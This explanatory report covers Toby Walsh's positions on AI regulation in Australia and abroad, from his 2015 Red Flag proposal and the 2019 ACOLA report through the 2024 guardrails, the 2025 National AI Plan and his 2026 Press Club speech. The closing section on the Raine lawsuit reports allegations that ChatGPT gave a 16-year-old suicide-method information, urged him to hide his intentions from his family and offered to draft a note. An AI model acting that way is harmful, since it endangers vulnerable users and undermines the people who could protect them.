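# Toby Walsh on regulating artificial intelligence in Australia and abroad

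## Early proposals for specific rules and the 2019 ACOLA report

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, and chief scientist of its AI institute, UNSW.ai. He studied mathematics and physics at Cambridge and took his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. He is known among researchers for constraint programming, which means getting a computer to find a solution, such as a delivery schedule, that satisfies many conditions at once. His four books for general readers are *It's Alive!*, *2062*, *Machines Behaving Badly* and *Faking It*. Since 2015 he has also campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons because, as he told The Sunday Guardian in *Toby Walsh, AI expert, is racing to stop the killer robots*, "you can't have machines deciding whether humans live or die".

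Walsh has advised Australian governments on AI and has become a public critic of how they regulate it. According to UNSW's *Dangerously unprepared* (2026), he called for robust regulation in a 2026 speech at the National Press Club and warned that the federal government was failing to keep pace. But in 2015 he wanted one narrow rule about machines that pass for people, and in 2019 he co-chaired a report that mainly advised relying on existing Australian law.

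### Four ways of governing AI

The Australian debate centres on a choice between four ways of governing AI. Each would treat differently a bank whose website chatbot never tells customers that it is a machine.

Voluntary ethics principles are published statements of how people should build and use AI, with no penalty for ignoring them. A government might write that customers should know when they are dealing with AI, and a bank could endorse the principle without changing anything it does. Under self-regulation, companies set and police their own rules. The bank might promise to label its chatbot and check its own compliance, but no regulator could make it keep the label if it later found that the label put customers off.

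Existing laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination, safety and other matters apply to AI even where they aren't specific to it. Australian consumer law bans misleading conduct by businesses, so a customer who mistook a bank's chatbot for a human adviser could complain. The bank would reply that it never claimed the adviser was human, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether its silence was misleading. With AI-specific law, Parliament settles the question beforehand by requiring chatbots to identify themselves and setting a penalty, either in a single AI Act or in amendments to several statutes. A country can combine these approaches, and people disagree about how much it should rely on AI-specific law.

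### Turing's Red Flag

In *Turing's Red Flag*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in July 2016, Walsh (2015) called for a very narrow AI-specific law to stop people mistaking AI systems for humans. Designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction, including with other machines. Walsh argued that if you send a bot to negotiate the price of a car, it should be told whether it is dealing with a human dealer or a dealer's bot.

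He called this a summary of the law's intent. Lawyers and technologists would have to draft the law itself and define "autonomous system", which he provisionally and loosely defined as any system with some freedom to act independently. A self-driving car qualifies because it picks the route, even though the passenger picks the destination.

Walsh's proposed law is named after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed to test machine intelligence by asking whether a computer could pass for a person, and after the red flag that Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required somebody to carry in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh conceded that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it. Parliament dropped the flag in 1896, Britain had its first motoring death that same year, and in 1926 the country counted 134,000 serious road injuries, about one for every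 13 vehicles. These figures are weaker evidence for the flag than they seem, because traffic had grown enormously in the meantime and no government could have kept a walker in front of 1.7 million vehicles. Walsh wanted to keep the idea that the public has a right to a warning while a technology is still new. He allowed that society might repeal his law once AI became ordinary.

Walsh discussed four cases, giving the most space to driverless cars. In 2011, Nevada had passed the first law permitting them, and he thought it an oversight that the law did not require the cars to be identifiable as autonomous. Other drivers would behave differently if they knew a car was driverless. For example, they could follow it more closely in fog, assuming its radar could detect the road ahead. He suggested distinctive plates, like a learner driver's, or a flashing magenta light, and wanted the cars to broadcast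 their position and speed to nearby vehicles.

Walsh worried less about phone assistants. When he asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it replied with a joke about its "existential status". He granted that the joke fools few adults, but thought small children and people with dementia might be easier to deceive. Most online poker sites already banned bots, and he suspected that players would want to know if their opponent was a computer that never tired and could compute the odds very accurately. He was unsure about computer-written text. The Associated Press already used software to write most of its reports on American company earnings. Walsh supposed that readers might mind an unlabelled match report but not an unlabelled table of share prices.

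Walsh rejected the complaint that all this was premature and fed the hype about AI. He argued that driverless cars were only a few years off, that people overrate machines (his students had thought a robot dog had feelings), and that a technology is most dangerous while society is still getting used to it. He also admitted some drawbacks, since a machine that passes for human might make interactive fiction more engaging or be a better companion for an old person.

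The same historical analogy can also be used to argue against new AI rules. A writer in Britain's Law Gazette warned against a digital version of the Red Flag Act and preferred to leave regulation to existing bodies with expertise, but accepted that algorithms which make life-changing decisions might need rules. The 1865 Act is best known for stifling a new industry, so it is an odd symbol for a proposal to regulate one.

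Later laws on chatbots partly resemble Walsh's rule. California passed a law in 2018 against using an undisclosed bot to mislead people online in order to sell them something or sway their vote. The European Union's broader AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious anyway. Neither law includes Walsh's duty to inform other machines, and the resemblance does not show that legislators took the idea from him. On cars, *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) still treated the Red Flag law as a proposal and suggested special lanes for autonomous vehicles.

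### The ACOLA report

The 2019 report, by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), is much larger and more cautious. ACOLA is the joint forum of Australia's four learned academies, which cover the humanities, science, the social sciences, and technology and engineering. The National Science and Technology Council commissioned the study through the Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, with support from the Australian Research Council and two federal departments. Finkel launched it in July 2019 (ACOLA, *Human Intelligence the key to the Artificial Intelligence age*, 2019).

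Walsh, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, wrote for both Australia and New Zealand. Walsh chaired the group with the philosopher Neil Levy. The other five authors were the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, the sociologist Anthony Elliott, the philosopher James Maclaurin, the engineer Iven Mareels and the surgeon Fiona Wood. They reached six key findings:

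1. AI offers large economic, social and environmental gains along with global risks, among them unemployment and autonomous weapons, and a national strategy would help to steer it.
2. People will take up AI only if they trust it, and earning that trust takes consultation and public education.
3. Safe development depends on strong governance and on a responsive regulatory system that still encourages innovation.
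4. AI needs data and good digital infrastructure, including in rural and remote areas.
5. It also needs new skills, from the humanities as well as from engineering, and an immigration policy that helps to supply them.
6. An independently led AI body could bring government, universities and business together and develop ethical frameworks.

The group favoured restraint in regulation, though many people argue that AI requires a new set of laws. It thought that human rights frameworks and the rules on privacy and data security already gave "ample scope" to govern much of AI, and advised governments to apply existing frameworks to new problems and "make modifications only where necessary". Walsh and colleagues also advised against "premature action" on liability for accidents caused by AI systems, because neither lawyers nor AI researchers had agreed on definitions. They added that nobody who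 designs, makes, sells or uses such a system should escape responsibility by saying "the robot did it".

The group still described AI applications as "sporadically regulated" and expected industry sectors to need more regulation. The gap it discussed in most detail was automated decision-making, where an algorithm decides a loan or bail application and the person affected cannot find out why. The group reasoned that people cannot appeal against an algorithm's decision without knowing that an algorithm made it. Whoever uses the algorithm therefore has to inform them, explain in basic terms how it works and what factors it uses, and offer a simple way to appeal. The duty to inform people is similar to the Red Flag rule, but the reasoning behind it is different. Australian migration law already let people challenge a computer's decision in the same way as a minister's, and the group thought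 a standard process across the public and private sectors would be useful.

Europe had gone further with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It requires organisations to notify people of automated decisions and gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The group expected the GDPR to be one of the largest restraints on AI in Australia, because it applies to Australian firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The toughest framework the group described was therefore a foreign one, which slightly weakens the advice to rely on existing frameworks.

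The advice on an independent body is less clear. In places the group described a regulator. It cited the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates the communications sector, as a model, and listed rule making, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution among the possible functions. But the sixth key finding describes something closer to a research institute, where stakeholders train staff and share resources, and the group suggested that an existing organisation, such as Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, could take on the job. In a case study on legal decisions, the group advised against a new central authority for challenges to automated decisions, because it would soon have to act as a ministry for many departments at once. A government could therefore cite the report in support of either a regulator or a committee. The Australian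 government later appointed a temporary group of 12 experts, including Walsh, to advise it on AI.

For low-risk consumer products such as smartphones and home assistants, the group suggested an ethical certificate and a privacy label. Experts, consumer groups and industry would maintain the scheme, and an independent auditor would review it.

The group left artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that match the full breadth of human ability, out of scope. It expected such programs to take decades or even centuries, if they came at all, and put existential risk "well beyond the timeframe" of its work. It gave the example of AlphaZero, which had mastered chess and Go but could not translate English into Mandarin or read an X-ray. That was a fair description of AI in 2019, but within a few years a single model could do many unrelated tasks, and the report offers little guidance on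 regulating a system that has no single use.

Speaking for himself at the launch, Walsh said that AI offered great opportunities provided it did not "compromise our human values". In The New Daily's *Artificial Intelligence has mind-boggling potential, but the global risks are profound*, he dismissed talk of an AI race that one country would win, comparing AI with electricity, which everybody uses. However, FST Media quoted him complaining that federal funding was too small to make Australia competitive.

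In *Australia's AI future*, a journal article in which he declared his role in the ACOLA group, Walsh (2019) wrote that experts put human-level AI at least 40 years away and that the thing to worry about was "stupid AI". Algorithms that were not capable enough were already deciding who got a loan, welfare or a prison sentence. He gave the example of a system in New South Wales that predicted which individuals were likely to commit crimes. Police records cover only the crime that police have found, which depends on where they have patrolled, so an algorithm trained on those records may reproduce police habits as if they were facts about criminals. Walsh asked for great care before anyone handed such decisions to machines, but he did not call for a new law in that article.

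### The 2019 AI Ethics Principles

While the ACOLA group was finishing its work, the federal government was moving towards voluntary principles. Data61 wrote a discussion paper with eight draft principles, which CSIRO (2019) presented in April as a way to start a national conversation. Later that year the industry minister, Karen Andrews, released the final eight. Under these, AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human values and treat people fairly. They should also protect privacy, keep data secure, and work reliably and safely. Systems should be transparent enough for people to understand, people affected by them should be able to challenge their decisions, and someone should take responsibility for the results.

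National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and a smaller firm, Flamingo AI, signed up to test the AI ethics principles, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues AI ethics principles*. The transparency principle, which says people should be able to find out when an AI system is engaging with them, is roughly the Red Flag rule without the force of law.

Critics focused on that weakness. Sadler, in *Govt AI ethics ignore our laws*, reported that Monique Mann of Deakin University found the framework "fluffy" and wanted the government to enforce existing laws and strengthen regulation. In InnovationAus' *Alan Finkel on AI ethics and law*, Finkel called uncertainty about how existing laws apply to AI a significant danger. This counts against both the ACOLA group's default and the principles, because people can hardly rely on a law when they cannot tell whether it covers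 them.

The ACOLA report recorded an objection from the signatories of the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on machine learning, that ethics cannot replace binding human rights law. It also described how Google came to adopt its own rules. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon on drone video, and Google responded with a set of AI principles and a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Outsiders had no power to enforce the list. Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, whose view appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Both ethics & legislation are needed to address risks associated with AI*, thought the fundamental problem with such efforts was their reliance on corporate self-policing, and she wanted external oversight.

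There is still a decent case for principles, which are quick to produce. Australia went from draft to final text within a year, whereas a statute needs definitions that, according to the ACOLA group, nobody had yet agreed on. A minister can also revise principles without going back to Parliament. Australia's digital minister made a version of this argument to ZDNet, saying that businesses already operate under plenty of rules and that she was reluctant to build new ones for a technology without a clear use case.

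Principles can also lead to law. The ACOLA group recommended agreeing on values first, then writing guidelines, then regulations for particular sectors. ACOLA's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science consultation* (2019) accordingly called the eight draft principles "a strong framework" and asked for better regulatory mechanisms through existing institutions to accompany them. The submission gave the institution's view, not necessarily Walsh's. But law can be slow to follow principles. Chesterman (2023) found that a decade of such documents had produced broad consensus on norms for AI, while far less effort had gone into working out how to implement them.

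In *Machines Behaving Badly*, Walsh came closer to making the case against principles, which he had not made in his 2019 article or at the ACOLA launch. Korpela (2022), in *Toby Walsh (2022) Machines Behaving Badly*, summarises the final chapter as arguing that humans cannot yet build moral machines and so must not delegate "high-stakes decisions" to them. Walsh listed the qualities that trustworthy AI should have, such as explainability, fairness, respect for privacy and transparency, and much of his list resembles the government's eight principles. He also called for tighter regulation and public education, so he seems to have objected to stopping at the list. He acknowledged that people do not do better than machines on every count, writing in a passage quoted in Australian Book Review's *Machines Behaving Badly* that we are often "very poor at explaining ourselves".

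Walsh also wanted to keep the principles. In his lecture slides *AI and Ethics*, he borrowed those of medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just) and added a precautionary principle for AI. He also offered medicine as a model to Research Professional News, after telling a forum on AI and the law that researchers should not work on facial recognition at all. The comparison supports regulation more than principles, because doctors have a board that can stop them from practising as well as a code of ethics.

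## Australian consultations and foreign AI laws, 2023 to January 2026

### The 2023 consultation

In June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the federal government asked the public whether Australia needed more than voluntary principles and existing law to regulate AI. The industry minister, Ed Husic, launched a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI*, which reviewed the rules in Australia and abroad and identified possible gaps.

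Walsh, who had reviewed a companion report on generative AI, explained the regulatory choices to general readers in The Conversation's *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?* The United States favoured voluntary codes, Britain wanted its existing regulators to handle AI, and the European Union was drafting a law specifically for AI. Walsh expected the EU's law to spread, because 17 countries outside Europe already had privacy laws similar to the GDPR. He didn't say which model Australia should choose, and he thought the country's biggest risk was missing the economic opportunity. He was less neutral in another article that month. AsiaGlobal Online's *Toby Walsh* page lists it under a headline saying that without regulation like the EU's, the chatbot revolution could become a "Race of the Reckless".

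The consultation drew more than 500 submissions. Walsh later wrote that he had contributed to several, which he did not name. By November the government had still not replied, and he complained in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2023), a collection of academics' comments, that Australia was "at the back of the pack". He expected the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that Australia had just signed at a summit in Britain, to have "modest impact". He rated President Biden's executive order on AI more highly because it contained concrete measures, but warned that a later president could overturn it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

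The government released its interim response on 17 January 2024. According to Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government concluded that existing laws did not adequately address the risks of AI and said it would regulate instead of relying only on voluntary commitments. Brookes reported in *‘Light on and late’* that Husic declared the era of self-regulation over but gave no date for new rules.

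In *Australians are concerned about AI*, published in The Conversation, Walsh called the government's response "a little light and a little late". The government had promised voluntary safety standards, work on voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and an expert body to develop options for mandatory rules. He liked all three ideas but doubted that voluntary guidelines could protect that year's elections from deepfakes, and he pointed out that the EU had started drafting its law in 2020. He wrote that spam filters needed little regulation, but that biased facial recognition could lead to even more Indigenous people being wrongly imprisoned.

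Walsh also complained that Australia was investing too little in AI. It had announced less than $200 million, about a twentieth of Britain's figure, though its economy and population were around a third of Britain's. By his numbers, Britain was investing roughly seven times as much per person. He made this complaint at almost every stage of the consultations, so it would be wrong to describe him in these years as mainly wanting to restrain AI.

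### The expert group and the mandatory guardrails

On 14 February 2024, Husic appointed the temporary AI expert group, with Walsh as one of its 12 members. Nickels (2024), in *ADM+S researchers appointed to new Federal Government artificial intelligence expert group*, described its task as advising the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. The opposition approved of the members but objected to the timetable. Its digital economy spokesman, Paul Fletcher, asked how anyone could expect serious advice from a body due to close on 30 June, Cyber Daily reported. The group advised the government in private, so there is no public record of what each member argued. Walsh has since said that the government ignored almost all of his advice, including his view that Australia needed dedicated AI legislation, according to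 Information Age.

The group's work fed into a proposals paper that Husic released on 5 September 2024. It contained ten mandatory guardrails for developers, who build AI models and systems, and for deployers, the organisations that put them to use. The guardrails would apply in high-risk settings, which the government proposed to identify from principles instead of a fixed list. The test was how badly, and how widely, a use could harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or society at large. The government also proposed to count the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk, because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with them. Developers and deployers would have to:

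1. publish an accountability process, including a plan for complying with the rules
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system, and monitor it once it is in use
5. make sure that people can oversee it and intervene
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI, when AI has helped to decide something about them, and when it has generated content
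7. give affected people a way to challenge the result
8. share information about data and models with other firms in the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. assess and certify that they comply

A bank that used AI to decide on loans, for example, would have had to test the system for errors, tell applicants about it, let them contest a refusal and keep the evidence. The developer that sold the system would have had to tell the bank enough about the model to manage the risks. The sixth guardrail resembles Walsh's Red Flag law, and the seventh addresses the gap in automated decision-making that worried the ACOLA group.

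In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* to the proposal, Tapani Rinta-Kahila of the University of Queensland gave a practical reason for that seventh duty. Under Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients, people had no proper process to challenge the computer's result. He acknowledged that Robodebt was a simple calculation and not AI, but the same failure had occurred in a Dutch case that did involve AI.

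The government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day. Its first nine guardrails were nearly identical, but the tenth asked organisations to consult the people affected rather than certify compliance. Businesses could adopt the standard immediately and faced no penalty if they didn't.

The government had not decided how to make the other set of guardrails binding. It offered three options: write them into existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would adapt existing laws together, or pass a single Australian AI Act. The Australian Academy of Science preferred an Act and an independent regulator for consistency, as it recalled in *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025), which Walsh reviewed but did not write.

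In his own statement, collected by Scimex, Walsh welcomed the guardrails without choosing among the three options. "Good regulation takes time," he said, noting that the EU had begun more than five years earlier and that its Act was only now coming into force. He worried about how long Australia would take, and again said that the biggest risk was missing the opportunity. He had helped to shape the proposal as a member of the expert group, and he declared that membership.

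Other academics were less sure. Shaanan Cohney of the University of Melbourne predicted that such general duties would produce a culture of compliance, in which companies hire an auditor to tick boxes on a spreadsheet. He wanted rules written for particular industries. He also said that the EU's approach had imposed substantial costs without yet improving safety, though none of the EU Act's duties applied until the following February. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University doubted that companies would share details of data and models that they guard as trade secrets. Kai Zenner, who had advised a European parliamentarian during the negotiations on the EU Act, warned Australia against copying it completely, according to Capital Brief's *The lessons Australia must learn from the EU's sweeping AI curbs*.

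The public seemed to support regulation. In a 2023 survey that Nicole Gillespie of the University of Queensland described to Scimex, 70 per cent of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary, and only a third thought current safeguards were enough. The consultation closed on 4 October after four weeks, and the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024, *Taking responsibility*).

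### The cancelled advisory body and the AI Safety Institute

Husic had also promised a permanent AI advisory body to succeed the temporary group, and the 2024 budget funded it as part of a $21.6 million AI package. The plan was the closest the government came to creating the independent body that the ACOLA report had recommended. What happened to it is unusually well documented because the Senate ordered the government to release the papers.

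According to Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*, the department spent $188,337 on advertising, recruitment, background checks and probity advice, and chose 12 nominees from 275 applicants. Husic contacted the 12 in February 2025 to collect their documents, but they then heard nothing for six months. Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister in May, after Labor won re-election. In August, Ayres's office told the department to inform the nominees that the body would not go ahead, but decided not to tell the unsuccessful applicants. If nominees asked why, officials were to cite the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI".

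The papers explain how the government handled the cancellation better than why it cancelled. Fast change in AI is at least as good a reason for having a standing panel of experts as for abandoning one. A government spokesperson later gave a fuller explanation, saying that the new AI Safety Institute would give the government its own technical ability so that it would not rely "solely" on outsiders. That is a reasonable aim, but public servants who test models do a different job from independent experts who can tell a minister that a policy is wrong.

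The government announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, with $29.9 million in funding, as part of the industry department. Ayres said it would test and monitor AI models, advise on gaps in the law and work with similar institutes abroad. Walsh, who had previously said that Australia "desperately" needed such an institute, responded "Bravo!" in Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland also approved, but wanted a leader who would focus on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley, because the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models.

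The institute cannot give orders to those companies. Macdonald pointed out in *Government light touch regulation* that it is neither a regulator nor a statutory body, meaning one that Parliament sets up by law. Walsh was also a little less enthusiastic about the institute when he considered its budget. In May 2026 he told ABC News (2026) that its big challenge was to give meaningful advice "given the level of funding it's got".

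The government's decision to drop the advisory body troubled Walsh more. He told ABC Radio National afterwards that he was nervous Australia would repeat the mistakes it had made with social media, "possibly on steroids", Evans (2026) reported in *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts*.

### The National AI Plan and the case for existing law

The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), released on 2 December, aimed to capture the economic opportunity, share the benefits and keep Australians safe. It also dropped the mandatory guardrails. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a major reversal, since the government now considered existing laws sufficient, with minor changes for specific harms.

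The reversal followed advice from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In August 2025 the commission had urged ministers to pause the guardrails and to pass new AI laws only as a last resort. Its chair, Danielle Wood, gave the central reason in a clip replayed in ABC News' *Do We Need Legislation to Prevent AI from Taking Our Jobs?* (2025): the risks of AI are "mainly existing risks". A bank that refuses loans to women because of their sex breaks discrimination law whether the decision is made by software or a manager. A separate AI law would put a second set of duties on the same conduct, and firms would have to work out which applied.

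Defining AI is also a problem, one that had already troubled Walsh in 2015 and the ACOLA group in 2019. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia argued in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) that it is almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also capturing ordinary software. A law about discrimination or unsafe products doesn't need to define AI because it concerns the harm, whatever tool caused it, and it doesn't go out of date when the tool changes.

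Another argument for relying on existing law is that current regulators already have expertise in their fields. A medicines regulator understands medical devices and a financial regulator understands loans, while a new AI agency would have to learn both. Evans reported that the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said the government would therefore "empower every existing agency" to take responsibility for AI. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist at the University of Adelaide, told Scimex that in her experience building on existing governance is often the quickest and most effective way to protect people.

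Finally, the government feared losing investment. The commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade and raise productivity by 4.3 per cent. Australia is a small market that imports most of its AI, so a foreign company that needed a special Australian certificate might launch late or build its data centre elsewhere. Business groups made this argument, and Macdonald added that the United States and Britain were regulating lightly too. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, wanted enough regulation for protection and as little as possible beyond that. But the $116 billion is an estimate of what AI might add in total, and assessing the argument requires an estimate of what the guardrails would have cost.

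The case also depends on governments amending existing laws when they find gaps. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney, who welcomed that approach in principle, told Scimex that there was "very little political appetite" for it. Treasury had consulted on unfair trading practices and on competition rules for digital firms in 2024, but neither proposal had become law. He thought the delay hurt businesses as well as consumers, because nobody could predict the rules. His pessimism was not entirely justified, since Parliament had amended the Privacy Act in late 2024 to make organisations disclose some automated decisions from December 2026. Still, the guardrails would have required much more than a disclosure in a privacy policy, and the government never explained how the gaps it had found in January 2024 had closed by December 2025.

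### Walsh's reply

Walsh had answered the Productivity Commission in September 2025, in the same ABC News interview. He accepted that the economic gains could be very large and wanted Australia to have them. But the commission had compared AI with the steam engine. Walsh replied that the Industrial Revolution had brought a great deal of regulation, including labour laws that kept children out of the mines, along with unions, pensions, public schooling and a welfare state. He said AI was also spreading much faster, leaving people less time to adjust.

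This is a good argument against the view that regulation must hold back a new technology. It is a weaker argument against the government's position, because most of those reforms were general laws on work, education and poverty rather than laws about steam engines. That makes them closer to the commission's approach than to an AI Act. Walsh left open whether protecting jobs from AI required formal regulation. He praised the mining company Rio Tinto, which automated its trucks and promised the 300 or so affected drivers other work.

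He responded more sharply to the plan in comments that Scimex published on the day the plan was released, saying that AI would introduce "fresh harms" outside existing regulation. He asked why Australia didn't need new AI regulation if such regulation was "good enough for Europe". He added that "we don't let the drug industry regulate itself", and that governments had regulated social media only after it had harmed many young people.

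The argument about fresh harms is his strongest, because it contradicts the commission's premise that AI's risks are mainly old ones. But he gave no example in that statement of a harm that existing law would miss. The comparison with drugs goes too far, since companies that sell AI in Australia remain subject to existing law. It works better as a point about timing, because a drug company must prove its product is safe before selling it, whereas a consumer regulator usually acts after a complaint. The guardrails on testing and certification would have moved AI regulation some way towards the drug model.

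Walsh also compared the plan with Britain's, which promised far more money. Britain had no AI Act either, so the comparison supports his case for investment but not for new law. He recalled that the ACOLA report had also called for more regulation, although its preference for existing frameworks was close to what the government was now proposing.

### The EU AI Act

The European law Walsh appealed to sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans the riskiest, such as social scoring by governments or companies, manipulation that causes serious harm, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

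High-risk uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, are legal but carry duties. The Strategist explains that developers must train these systems on adequate data, manage risks and provide for human oversight. They must also check that a system complies before selling it. Chatbots are classed as lower risk, and Fortune (2024) contrasts their simple disclosure duty with the stringent testing of AI in healthcare. Spam filters and most other software carry no new duties.

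General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. The EU therefore gave their developers separate duties, including documenting the model, publishing a summary of its training data and adopting a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A central EU authority, the AI Office, enforces these rules, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In 2024, Noetel urged Australia to learn from this part of the Act because an Australian business that uses a frontier model has little control over how it works.

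The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. Most duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. As of January 2026, the European Parliament and the member states had not agreed to the delay.

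The Act's high-risk rules, the part closest to the Australian guardrails, had not yet started when Walsh asked why regulation that was good enough for Europe was not needed in Australia. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had proposed delaying them. Nobody could yet point to results from these rules, good or bad. The timing doesn't show that the Act is a mistake, but it supports Walsh's own remark that good regulation takes time.

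Walsh's comments on the Act were mostly favourable. He had called it a likely precedent in 2023 and wrote in January 2024 that the EU had "led the way". His main reservation, which he gave to ABC News, was that the Act contained "very little" to stop machines from replacing workers and did more to protect the public from new harms, such as subliminal advertising and manipulation. Australian unions wanted a national AI Act partly to prevent such job losses, so a copy of the European law would have disappointed them. Walsh did not discuss in these comments what the Act costs companies, which Cohney had raised as an objection and which the Australian government took more seriously than any other objection.

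### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Companies must manage the risks of such AI, provide human oversight and tell users that they are dealing with AI. They must also label AI-generated content, and developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. Large foreign providers need a representative in the country. The law bans no uses of AI, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), which is trivial for a large technology company. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

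South Korea is a useful comparison for Australia because it is a middle-sized economy that passed an AI-specific law even though it wants AI investment. A week after the law took effect, ABC radio's *AM* ran a three-minute item on whether Australia should follow suit, with Walsh and the entrepreneur Karthik Venkatasubramanian as guests. The programme page, *Is AI Regulation Required in Australia?* (Dendrinos, 2026), lists Walsh's appearance but does not record any opinion from him on the Korean law's specific rules.

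## The National Press Club speech and the case against self-regulation, February 2026

On 25 February 2026, less than a month after that broadcast, Walsh spoke at the National Press Club in Canberra, where politicians and other public figures give televised addresses and take questions from journalists. He had called the speech *AI: doom or boom?*, but according to UNSW, he said the title should have been "boom AND doom".

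### The argument

Walsh began with the benefits of AI in healthcare, education and retail, and expected it to transform lives much as electricity had. He then turned to the industry. AAP's *Warning of ‘supercharged harm’ from unregulated AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies have "huge financial incentives" to move fast and break things, including "the mental health of our youth". If he is right, a company that regulates itself would have to give up revenue that its competitors can keep.

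Walsh then compared AI with social media, which governments let grow for more than a decade before they passed strict rules. He thought AI was more persuasive and would "supercharge" the same harms. He feared he would be back in three or four years to say "we tried to warn you". He concluded that AI was bringing "fresh harms" that needed "fresh laws", Information Age reported.

Walsh asked politicians what made Australia so special that it would see the benefits of AI without the new AI laws that other nations were introducing, and said he had never heard a good answer. The question is less awkward for the government than it sounds, because the United States and Britain had no comprehensive AI law either, and few people think they are missing the benefits. A minister could also have replied that Australian law already covered the harms, which was the position of the National AI Plan. Whether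 existing law does cover them matters more than how many other countries have legislated.

To explain the government's reluctance, Walsh also said that big tech had taken up lobbying in Canberra and had given more to political parties at the last election than mining had (Burgess 2026, *Australia at risk of 'supercharged' harm from unregulated AI, Toby Walsh warns*). Donations may buy access, but they don't show why ministers dropped the guardrails, and the Productivity Commission had openly advised ministers to pause them.

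News of the cancelled advisory body had broken the day before. Walsh asked why a government would not want independent advice that experts gave "at no cost, and in private". He promised that he and his colleagues from the temporary AI expert group would keep advising "fearlessly", but in public, and expected this to be much more uncomfortable for ministers than for him. He kept the promise. In October he wrote in The Guardian that a parliamentary committee should have asked OpenAI harder questions, and a senator then demanded to know why he had not given the committee those questions, according to Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

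### The Raine lawsuit

Walsh said that his anger with the technology companies had turned to outrage over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, says that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. Walsh told the Press Club that he hoped the family would win.

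His most serious charge was that OpenAI had deliberately removed longstanding safeguards to keep people using ChatGPT. He said that internal policy documents, which had come out when the two sides exchanged evidence, proved it. But the lawyers base this claim largely on three documents that OpenAI had published itself:

- Guidelines from 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
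- In May 2024, five days before it launched the GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its first Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. ChatGPT was now to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis contacts. It was not to "change or quit the conversation".
- In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking extra care. The model still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm.

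OpenAI loosened its rules twice in the year before Adam died, but the old rule may not have been the better safeguard. The lawyers read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and someone who confides that he feels suicidal is not asking for that. A flat refusal might also leave him more alone. OpenAI described the 2025 changes as giving users more autonomy. The lawyers infer from the timing and the competition with Google that its real motive was to increase engagement, which they will have to prove.

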